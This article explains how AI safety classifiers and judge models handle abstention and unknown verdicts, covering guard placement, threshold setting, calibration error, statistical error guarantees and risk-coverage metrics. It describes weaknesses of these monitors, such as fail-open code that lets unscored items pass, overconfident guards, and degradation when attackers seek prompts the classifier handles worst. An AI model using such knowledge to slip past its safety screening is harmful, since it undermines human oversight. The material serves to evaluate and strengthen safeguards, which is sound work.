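# Scoring abstention and "unknown" verdicts in AI safety classifiers

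## How safety screening works and where unknown verdicts come from

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and decides whether to flag it as harmful. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and other AI systems to stop harmful content before it reaches anyone. Researchers use them to score safety tests, where a single run can produce more text than a person could read. In the simplest design, the classifier either flags an item or passes it. In practice, it can also return an unknown verdict. It may be too unsure to decide, choose a label somewhere between harmful and harmless, refuse the task, or send back text in which no program can find an answer. Unknown verdicts make it harder to measure how often the classifier is right.

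### Guard models and judge models

A guard model is a classifier trained to screen for safety that runs alongside another AI system. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes two places it can sit. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, so the main model doesn't have to process requests that the product will refuse. An output guard checks the main model's response before the user sees it, and catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Some products use only one of the two. Both add delay, and an output guard may force the product to hold back text until the check finishes. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the completion through an ensemble of classifiers.

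*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a test of language models on dangerous medical questions, placed several guards in front of the models. If the guard judged a query unsafe, the system blocked it and returned a standard refusal. It let every other query through. Two small guards, Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries. Llama-Guard-3-1B also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical queries, and ShieldGemma-2B blocked 1.3%. A live filter like this must handle every query, including any on which the guard has reached no decision.

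A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict on another model's output. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a judge as receiving one or two pieces of text and an instruction, and returning a label from a small fixed set. In a safety test, researchers send a batch of harmful requests to the model under test, collect the replies and have the judge mark each one. The headline score is a count of the judge's verdicts. Because no user is waiting for an answer, the judge can write out its reasons at length, but a second program then has to extract the verdict from that text. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security risks, uses another language model to do this. The extracting model's instructions require exactly as many verdicts as there were questions and allow only true or false, so the data cannot show when a judge left a question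 open.

General-purpose models and guard models can err in different directions. The benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested both on the same items. On average, the general-purpose models flagged 33% of the harmless items and passed 18% of the harmful ones. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, flagged only 5% of the harmless items but passed 35% of the harmful ones. Google's ShieldGemma 9B passed half of the harmful items.

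### From a score to a verdict

Most verdicts come from a numeric score. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. In a sample result from OpenAI, hate has a score of 0.95 and is flagged, while violence has a score of 0.12 and is not. DuoGuard, a small guard model, computes a probability for each of twelve risk categories and counts the text as unsafe if any of them exceeds 0.5. A guard that writes its verdict as a word also has a score, which is the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe" when writing its verdict.

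Whoever runs the classifier chooses the cut-off, and that choice can greatly affect how much harmful content it catches. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, reports the share of harmful items each guard catches when its threshold allows a fixed rate of false alarms. The guard Aegis-Guard-D caught an average of 43.5% of harmful prompts with false alarms at 1%, and 75.4% with false alarms at 5%.

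A classifier with a single threshold gives a verdict for every score, even 0.51. To let it abstain, its operator sets two thresholds. The classifier might then flag everything above 0.7, pass everything below 0.3 and leave anything in between undecided. This treats scores near 0 or 1 as confident and scores near the middle as unsure. Setting thresholds doesn't guarantee that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.95 is right 95 times in 100.

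The operator can also use the scores without withholding any verdict. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, suggests using the flag for a first decision and then the category scores for routing or human-review queues.

### Five sources of an unknown verdict

Some unknown verdicts occur because the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold. For classifiers, abstention is best defined as this kind of verdict. Research on chatbots uses the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, which includes a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful. A guard model that confidently flags a request for a weapon has not abstained in the classifier sense, even though the user gets no answer.

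Some safety classifiers have a middle label that can look like abstention but is one of the model's trained answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for instance, labels content safe, unsafe or controversial. Developers train such a model to use the third label for a certain kind of content, and it may do so with high confidence. Changing an abstention threshold therefore does not remove the label.

Judge refusal happens when a judge model declines to assess an item, usually because the item itself is sensitive. The judge in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, refused to score two of six safety items regardless of what the tested model replied, so those refusals carried no information about the replies.

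Malformed output is a reply from which no verdict can be read. The judge may name both labels, copy out the answer template without filling it in, or reach its length limit before giving a conclusion. Whether a reply counts as malformed depends partly on the program that reads it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models, treats missing, ambiguous and conflicting decisions as invalid and does not infer a verdict from free text. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six patterns in turn, the last of which takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the reply. It records the verdict as undefined only if all six fail.

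The answer format researchers require also affects how many verdicts are readable. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges vary from run to run, about 76% of one judge's calls gave a readable verdict. In the main experiment, the software forced every reply into a fixed structure, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. A high rate of malformed output may reflect the set-up more than the judge's grasp of the question. Some studies exclude models that often produce malformed output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) kept only models that produced valid JSON, a standard data format, in at least 90% of replies, which left 30 of the 37 candidates.

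The most mundane source of unknown verdicts is technical failure. If the request times out, the network drops or the service returns an error, the classifier may never have read the item. Microsoft advises developers to check that its content filter's result contains no error object, since the filter can fail while the rest of the system keeps running. The code around the filter then determines whether the system lets the item through without a verdict (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for developers, treats a missing violence score as zero and blocks only scores above 0.5. An item with no score would pass, so the check fails open, perhaps without the developer noticing.

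Logs often merge these sources. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has an explicit "unknown" label, which many studies lack, but applies it both to failed calls and to replies that its program could not parse. Bellibatlu and colleagues count refusals and malformed replies separately. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of passages from a medical collection and asked which was more relevant to a query. Of 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 ended in a refusal and 168 came back malformed. Software that counted the refusals as malformed replies would report a format failure rate of 41.7%, but the true rate was 22.4% of the calls that the judge attempted. A second attempt may fix a timeout, and a stricter output format may fix malformed replies, but neither should change a middle label that the judge gave confidently.

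### Items on which people disagree

An unknown verdict from any of the five sources is different from a dispute about the right answer. The verdict reflects what happened during screening, whereas a dispute concerns the reference label, which is the answer researchers treat as correct when they score the verdict. For example, people can disagree over whether a violent joke is harmful even though a classifier flags it with a score of 0.99. A classifier may also return "unknown" for a coded message that any informed reader would call dangerous.

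Benchmark builders can settle such disputes before any classifier runs. For one of their four tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only comparisons with at least two human votes and a clear majority. For *TRACE*, a benchmark for guard models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three language models label each item and used the majority label. Both methods give every remaining item a definite label, so a reader of the final data cannot tell an easy case from one decided by a narrow vote.

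A classifier's error rate depends on how the benchmark's builders label items as well as on its own behaviour, and the effect of labelling can be large. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, took most of their 79,331 items from a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and labelled those items unsafe if they scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 90.6% to 24.4%. With that change, one guard model's precision (the share of its flagged items that are labelled unsafe) fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, although its verdicts stayed the same. Because the toxicity scores are automatic, these results do not measure how far people disagree.

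### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 chatbot outputs whose true labels nobody disputes. Of these, 100 are harmful, so the prevalence of harm is 10%. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| True label | Flagged | Passed | Unknown | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 765 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 775 | 120 | 1,000 |

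Coverage is the share of items that receive a definite verdict. Here 880 of the 1,000 items do, so coverage is 88%.

Selective risk is the error rate among the items that received a definite verdict, so it excludes the 120 unknown items. The classifier passed 10 harmful outputs and flagged 45 harmless ones, which gives 55 errors in 880 items, or a selective risk of 6.25%.

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Both denominators include the items that the classifier left undecided. If only the 70 decided harmful items were counted, the miss rate would be 14.3%, so anyone who publishes a miss rate needs to state its denominator.

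A classifier that always decides and misses 10% of harmful outputs catches the other 90%. This classifier also misses 10%, but it catches only 60%. It returns an unknown verdict for the remaining 30%, and what happens to those outputs depends on how the system handles unknown verdicts.

Coverage also differs between the two classes, which the overall figure of 88% doesn't show. The classifier decided 810 of the 900 harmless outputs (90%) but only 70 of the 100 harmful ones (70%). The overall figure is close to the harmless one because harmless outputs are nine times as common. Harmful outputs make up 30 of the 120 undecided outputs (25%), compared with 10% of the whole set. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the general point about judges that refuse sensitive material, whose absent verdicts are "not missing at random".

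### What published comparisons report

Comparisons of guard models mostly use measures designed for classifiers that give only two answers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which is 60% in the example. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 60 out of 105, or 57%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

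Wu and colleagues ranked 18 guard models in this way, adding the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. On prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard had a miss rate of 9.58% and a recall of 90.42%. These add up to 100%, compared with 70% in the worked example. Every harmful item counted for PolyGuard therefore has a definite label, but some undecided items may have been relabelled or dropped. The formulas allow only two predictions, safe and unsafe, even though the ranking includes Qwen3Guard, which has a third label. Artificial Analysis also converted each guard's output into safe or unsafe, in a comparison that was a partnership with NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's models. It gives no rule for unreadable replies or for Qwen3Guard's middle label.

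Harsh and colleagues are more open about their scoring. In their comparison of 14 guard models, they state that they counted "controversial" as unsafe and excluded outputs marked as errors. How "controversial" is counted alone determines whether Qwen3Guard ranks first or tenth by recall. They do not report how many errors they excluded.

Two of the paper's tables can be used to estimate how many unsafe items received no verdict. One gives each model's recall, and the other gives its misses as a share of all 43,393 unsafe items. For thirteen of the models, the two figures add up to roughly 100%. For GuardReasoner, a 3-billion-parameter model, they are 51.1% and 39.0%. If recall covers only the items that received a verdict, as the rule about errors implies, then GuardReasoner missed 48.9% of the unsafe items it decided. Since those misses are 39.0% of all unsafe items, it would have decided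 about 80% of them and left roughly a fifth, close to 9,000, without a verdict. If recall was instead computed over all unsafe items, about a tenth had no verdict. The ranking places GuardReasoner tenth and doesn't indicate beside its score that any verdicts are missing.

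## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Suppose a classifier flags scores above 0.7, passes scores below 0.3 and abstains in between. The operator needs a reason for choosing those two thresholds. One method is to assign a numerical penalty to each kind of mistake and to a review, then calculate the thresholds from the penalties. Another is to fix a target error rate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. The penalty method requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, which many guard models do not produce. The error-rate method works without accurate probabilities, but its guarantee covers less than it appears to.

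### Deriving the cut-offs from costs

The cost method goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and published it in papers in 1957 and 1970. Such a machine could reject a smudged letter and leave it to a person, which makes extra work but is usually better than misreading the letter.

For a safety classifier, let p be the probability that an item is harmful. Passing a harmful item costs m, flagging a harmless one costs f, and a review costs r whatever the item turns out to be. Correct verdicts cost nothing, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The expected costs are then:

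- pass: p × m
- flag: (1 − p) × f
- review: r

Passing has a lower expected loss than review when p is below r/m, and flagging does when p is above 1 − r/f. Review has the lowest expected loss between those two cut-offs.

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, so that m = 10, f = 1 and r = 0.2. The cut-offs are then 0.2/10 = 0.02 and 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8.

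| Probability of harm | Pass | Flag | Review | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Flag |

An item that is 95% likely to be harmless still goes to review, because the penalty for passing a harmful item is so high. With these penalties, the abstention band is far from symmetrical around 0.5, so abstaining only on scores near 0.5 would be a mistake.

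The band exists only if r/m is smaller than 1 − r/f, which rearranges to r < mf/(m + f). Here the limit is 10/11, or about 0.91. An operator without reviewers would switch from passing to flagging at p = f/(m + f), about 0.09, where either choice has an expected loss of 0.91. The better choice has a lower expected loss at every other p, so review is never worthwhile if r is above 0.91.

Chow's rule is often simplified so that both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the review band as c to 1 − c, so a review cost of 0.2 produces a band from 0.2 to 0.8. Making a miss cost ten times as much moves the lower cut-off from 0.2 to 0.02 and doesn't change the upper one. The lower cut-off therefore depends heavily on the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, which operators may struggle to estimate. If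 they can say only that a miss costs between 5 and 50 times as much as a false alarm, the lower cut-off could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.04.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The p in Chow's rule is the true probability of harm, but the operator has only the classifier's score. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice.

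If a calibrated classifier scores 1,000 items at 0.01, 10 of them are harmful. Passing them all gives a loss of 100 and reviewing them all gives a loss of 200, so the rule correctly passes them. If the classifier is miscalibrated and 50 of them are harmful, passing them all gives a loss of 500, and the operator cannot tell this from the scores.

Miscalibration does harm only when it puts an item on the wrong side of a cut-off, because the rule uses only whether p is above or below each cut-off. With an upper cut-off of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Miscalibration can easily put an item on the wrong side of a cut-off of 0.02, and checking for this takes many labelled examples because the operator has to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

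Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. If predictions in a bin average 95% confidence and 80% of them are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

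*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error for nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks, taking each guard's confidence from the probabilities of its label words. Among the six guards that could screen prompts, average error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama-Guard. All nine could screen responses, with averages from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench safety test. An error above 10% is typically considered poor calibration, and every guard's average exceeded that.

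The guards were mostly overconfident. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%. Under Chow's rule, an overconfident guard sends too few items to review.

Calibration also varied widely with the material. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Llama-Guard's error on replies to jailbreaks also depended on which chatbot wrote them, at 10.5% for Llama 2 and 49.4% for Solar. Cut-offs that suit one chatbot may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same guard and the same penalties.

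Expected calibration error is only a rough guide to whether Chow's rule will work. With ten bins, harm scores of 0.01 and 0.08 fall in the same bin, since they correspond to 99% and 92% confidence that the item is safe. A cut-off of 0.02 falls inside that bin, so expected calibration error cannot show whether the cut-off is in the right place.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the guards' scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can make extreme probabilities more moderate. They fitted the constant on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. Given a single space as a prompt,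 WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5% and Aegis-Guard-D put it at 29.4%. On prompts, the correction reduced error for five of the six guards, by at most about three percentage points, but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. On responses, it raised MD-Judge's error to 33.3%.

These guards are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, but their confidence is less reliable than that of its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which has an average error of 8.75%. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma models started with errors above 48%. Temperature scaling and extra training roughly halved these errors, to about 25%.

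### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Confidence scores that are inaccurate as probabilities may still rank items well. If wrong verdicts tend to have the lowest confidence, an operator can reduce errors by withholding the least confident verdicts. The operator must then decide how many to withhold.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets out a method for choosing a judge model's threshold. The method accepts a verdict only when the judge is certain enough of it. The operator chooses a target error rate, say 10%, and a confidence level, say 95%. The method then looks for a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

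The operator begins with a calibration set, a sample of items with known correct labels. The judge gives a verdict on each item without seeing the label, and each verdict gets an uncertainty score. Badshah and colleagues use the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), as this score, where p is the probability that the judge gave to the word "True". Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5.

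For any threshold on that score, the operator can count the accepted verdicts, n, and the wrong ones among them, w. The observed error rate w/n may be low by luck, so the method replaces it with a Clopper-Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which a sample of n verdicts would contain w or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. It equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and n − w. The operator then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target.

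Here is an invented example with 200 calibration items and a target of 10%.

| Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 150 | 10 | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 13.6% |

The loosest qualifying threshold accepts 100 verdicts, so coverage is 50%. Accepting only 50 verdicts halves the observed error but gives a slightly higher bound, because 50 verdicts are weaker evidence than 100. A threshold that accepts fewer than 29 verdicts cannot qualify even if all of them are right.

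An operator who looked only at the observed error would accept all 200 verdicts, since 9.5% is below 10%. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this shortcut in simulations. With 200 calibration points and a 5% target, its error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The Clopper-Pearson rule never exceeded the target, but it accepted almost nothing at a target this strict.

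### Coverage and error in practice

Badshah and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 factual questions from each of four benchmarks. Two language models answered the questions, and four models judged the answers. A judge that was too uncertain was given web search results and tried again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt. If it was still too uncertain, it abstained. The researchers repeated the test 100 times, each time using a random half of the questions for calibration and the other half for measurement.

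The table gives average coverage, then average error among accepted verdicts, for the judge Qwen3-14B marking answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 21% / 4% | 78% / 9% | 100% / 14% |
| PopQA | 19% / 2% | 89% / 9% | 100% / 12% |
| HotpotQA | 2% / 2% | 26% / 8% | 86% / 18% |
| NQ-Open | 0% / 0% | 5% / 5% | 81% / 18% |

Error stayed within the target throughout, but coverage was low at strict targets. On NQ-Open, the judge met the 5% target by abstaining on almost every item. Where coverage was 100%, the judge was accurate enough to meet the target without abstaining.

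Much of the coverage came from the web search. With an error target of 20%, the judge Qwen3-8B covered 7% of NQ-Open without the search and 82% with it. A better uncertainty score also helped. With a target of 10%, training a small add-on to predict the judge's mistakes raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. The choice of score affects coverage, but the error bound is valid for any score.

The error rates in the table are averages over 100 splits, but the guarantee applies to each calibration set separately. The error rate typically varied by one or two percentage points between splits, so with an average of 9% and a target of 10%, a fair number of splits could still exceed the target.

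None of these questions concern safety. A web search can show who voiced a cartoon character but may not settle whether a reply is harmful. Another language model assigned the "correct" labels by comparing each answer with a reference. A safety team would need labels for harm, which people often disagree about, and its classifier would face users trying to fool it.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied a similar method to judges that choose the better of two responses. They counted a judgment as an error if it disagreed with the human choice, or with the majority choice where several people had voted. Unlike Badshah and colleagues, they report how often individual runs met the target. They used 500 calibration items, a confidence level of 90% and 1,000 random splits. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, their method met the target in 90.8% of runs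 and covered 55.7% of items. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose the threshold from the observed error, they covered 57.7% of items but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

Jung and colleagues also tried treating the judge's probability as calibrated, so a target of 85% agreement meant accepting every verdict with at least 85% confidence. On a set of chatbot conversations, this met the target in 0.1% of runs. GPT-4's stated probabilities were too high, as the guards' were. The researchers got a better confidence score by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%.

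The full system starts with a cheap judge, moves to a stronger one when confidence is too low, and abstains if the last judge's confidence is also too low. Human annotators tended to disagree more on the items it left undecided, where an average of 81.5% sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the items it decided. Some abstentions therefore reflect real disagreement about the answer, at least in judgements of preference.

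### Searching many thresholds

A Clopper-Pearson bound with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being too low. That is acceptable for a single threshold chosen in advance, but an operator who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage is more likely to pick one whose bound is too low.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With the four thresholds in the example above, each bound would need 98.75% confidence. None would then qualify, and coverage would drop from 50% to zero.

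The correction is stricter when the search is larger. Badshah and colleagues search over pairs of thresholds, with one threshold for each attempt. With 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs, and a pair would then need 160 accepted verdicts with no errors to certify a 10% target. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 10% target, the correction reduced coverage on TriviaQA from 63% to 1%. At a 20% target, it reduced coverage on TriviaQA only from 100% to 93%, but on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%.

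Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results. They argue that the correction is far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, and that the observed error stayed within the target without it. Both points are reasonable, but only test results show that the error stays within the target at the high coverage they report. The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, or to the corrected thresholds, which give much lower coverage.

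Jung and colleagues avoid most of this loss with fixed-sequence testing. They start with the strictest threshold, loosen it one step at a time and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly approves the first bad one it tests. At the 95% confidence level, the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. In the example, the procedure would approve the thresholds that accept 50 and 100 verdicts, stop at 150 and keep coverage at 50%. The operator must fix the order in advance. The first threshold must also accept enough items, or the procedure will stop at once.

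### What the guarantee leaves out

The methods of Badshah and colleagues and of Jung and colleagues limit the error rate over all accepted verdicts, counting every error equally. In safety screening, that can hide a complete failure to catch harmful items. Suppose a judge gives accepted verdicts on 1,000 items, 20 of them harmful, and passes every item. Its error rate is 2%, but its miss rate is 100%, assuming no harmful items were left undecided. If these were calibration data, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate would be about 2.9%, which is within a target of 5%.

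Every miss is an error, so the share of accepted harmful items that the judge passes is at most the overall error rate divided by the prevalence of harm among accepted items. If that prevalence is 2%, the judge could pass every accepted harmful item and still meet an error limit of 5%. A limit of 0.5% would guarantee that it passes no more than a quarter of them. A limit on overall error therefore usefully limits misses only when it is well below the prevalence, and the judges in these experiments accepted very few items at such strict limits.

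At the penalties used earlier, 10 per miss and 1 per false alarm, the 20 misses total 200, while 20 false alarms would total 20. Chow's rule takes this difference into account, whereas the overall error rate counts both kinds of error equally.

Researchers have known about this limit since at least 2017, when Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, guaranteed an overall error rate for image classifiers that abstain but left control of false positives and false negatives to future work. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) compared two common ways of abstaining and found it still unclear how to extend either to these two error types.

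### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

A classifier that outputs a harm score can have two cut-offs, each set with examples from a single class. Harmful examples determine the cut-off for passing, because only harmful items can be wrongly passed, and harmless examples determine the cut-off for flagging. The classifier abstains on scores between the two.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a method for limiting one class's error in this way. It ranks the scores of held-out examples from that class and calculates which position in the ranking can safely serve as the threshold. With 200 harmful examples and a maximum miss rate of 5%, an operator who passes only items that score below the fifth-lowest harmful example would miss four of the 200. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is then about 2.6%.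 Using the sixth-lowest would raise that chance to 6.2%, which is too high for 95% confidence. The calculation fixes the position before anyone looks at the scores, so it needs no correction for searching over thresholds.

The main difficulty is finding enough harmful examples. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample would need to include about 2,950 labelled outputs to yield that many. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 harmful examples, or about 15,000 labelled outputs. The operator can collect harmful examples separately, since the miss rate does not depend on how common harm is, but they need to resemble the harmful outputs that occur in use.

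*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms instead, and tests this method on classifiers that detect phishing emails. For Claude Sonnet 4, the method reduced the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, so twice as many phishing emails got through. Among 10,000 emails of which 2% are phishing, that would mean about 314 fewer false alarms and 13 more misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Limiting one kind of error can increase the other, so the operator still has to decide how much each matters.

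In the same experiments, Bista and colleagues asked general-purpose models for a score and got only 10 or 11 different values across the whole data set. A small change in the threshold therefore either has no effect or affects a large block of emails at once. Temperature scaling does not help, because it changes the values without separating emails that have the same score.

### When new items differ from the calibration set

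All of these guarantees assume that the calibration items and the items screened later come from the same mix. Zhou and Wang tested cases where the mix changes, using simulated data, machine sounds and AI-generated images. In one simulation, they calibrated on three groups of data and tested on three others. The Clopper-Pearson rule exceeded its 10% target in 27% of trials, although its confidence level allowed this in only 10%. It never exceeded the target when they mixed the same groups at random.

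The failures came from particular groups. The image test used pictures from seven image generators, some much harder to detect than others. With a target of 20%, the rule never failed when the new data included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. Results on a calibration set that mixes easy and hard material are therefore poor evidence of how the rule will perform on a stream of mostly hard material.

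Jung and colleagues got a better result. They calibrated on responses from some chatbots, tested on responses from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. They divided the chatbots at random, which may have made the two sets about equally difficult. In safety screening, the calibration data and the real inputs are unlikely to be equally difficult, because attackers look for the prompts on which a classifier does worst.

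Zhou and Wang also tried a cautious fix, which calculates a threshold for each known group and uses the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% target, this cut failures from 27% to 1% but reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. It also offers no guarantee for groups outside the calibration set. The other option is to recalibrate, which Badshah and colleagues say is necessary after any change to the task, the judge or the model it evaluates. An output guard would therefore need a new labelled sample each time the company updates the chatbot.

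## Measuring the trade between coverage and error

Each threshold gives a classifier one level of coverage and one error rate. This makes two classifiers hard to compare, since one may make fewer errors only because it abstains more often. Researchers therefore measure the error rate at every level of coverage and often condense the results into one number. That number depends on how often the classifier is wrong, how reliably it is more confident in correct verdicts than in wrong ones, how heavily the formula weights confident mistakes, and how common harmful items are in the test.

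### Building a risk-coverage curve

To build a risk-coverage curve, researchers sort a classifier's verdicts from most to least confident. They accept the most confident verdict, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, calculating the selective risk each time. Here is an invented list of ten verdicts.

| Rank | Confidence | Verdict | True label | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
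| 1 | 0.99 | Pass | Harmless | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Flag | Harmful | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Pass | Harmless | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Pass | Harmful | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Pass | Harmless | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | Flag | Harmful | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.78 | Pass | Harmless | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Flag | Harmless | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.61 | Flag | Harmful | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Flag | Harmless | 3 | 30% |

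Coverage rises by ten percentage points with each row, and the curve plots the last column against coverage. An operator who accepts the top five verdicts has 50% coverage and a selective risk of 20%.

Selective risk would average 30% at every level of coverage if confidence were unrelated to correctness. If confidence ranked the errors perfectly, the three wrong verdicts would come last and selective risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. This list falls between the two. Its curve is uneven because the confident mistake in fourth place raises the risk to 25% and the correct verdicts after it lower it again.

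*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* used these curves to compare two confidence scores for image classifiers: the network's highest class probability, and MC-dropout, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. On the image benchmark ImageNet, accepting the most confident 60% of predictions gave an error rate of 10% with the highest class probability and more than 20% with MC-dropout. The choice of confidence score can greatly change the error rate at a given coverage, even with the same classifier.

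### AURC and excess AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, as a summary. If the top k of n verdicts contain e(k) errors, then:

AURC = (1/n) × the sum of e(k)/k, for k from 1 to n

This is the average of the selective-risk column, and lower is better. In the example it is 0.153. A random order would give 0.30 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

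A classifier that is often wrong has a high AURC even if it gives every error lower confidence than every correct verdict. Geifman and colleagues therefore use the excess AURC, which is the classifier's AURC minus the lowest AURC that any ranking of the same verdicts could achieve. In the example, the best order puts the errors in places 8, 9 and 10 and has an AURC of 0.065, so the excess AURC is 0.088. In a large test with error rate r, the lowest possible AURC is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

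Many verdicts may have the same confidence, particularly if a model outputs its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10. The order of tied verdicts is arbitrary, and a lucky order can improve the result. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by averaging the risk over all possible orders of the tied items.

### Selective risk and generalized risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. They propose generalized risk, which is the number of errors among accepted items divided by the total number of items, including those on which the system abstained.

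Selective risk is the chance that a definite verdict is wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, 55 of the 880 definite verdicts were wrong, so selective risk was 6.25%. Generalized risk is the chance that a new output will receive a wrong verdict, when we don't yet know whether the classifier will abstain on it. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, which in the example is 55/1,000, or 5.5%.

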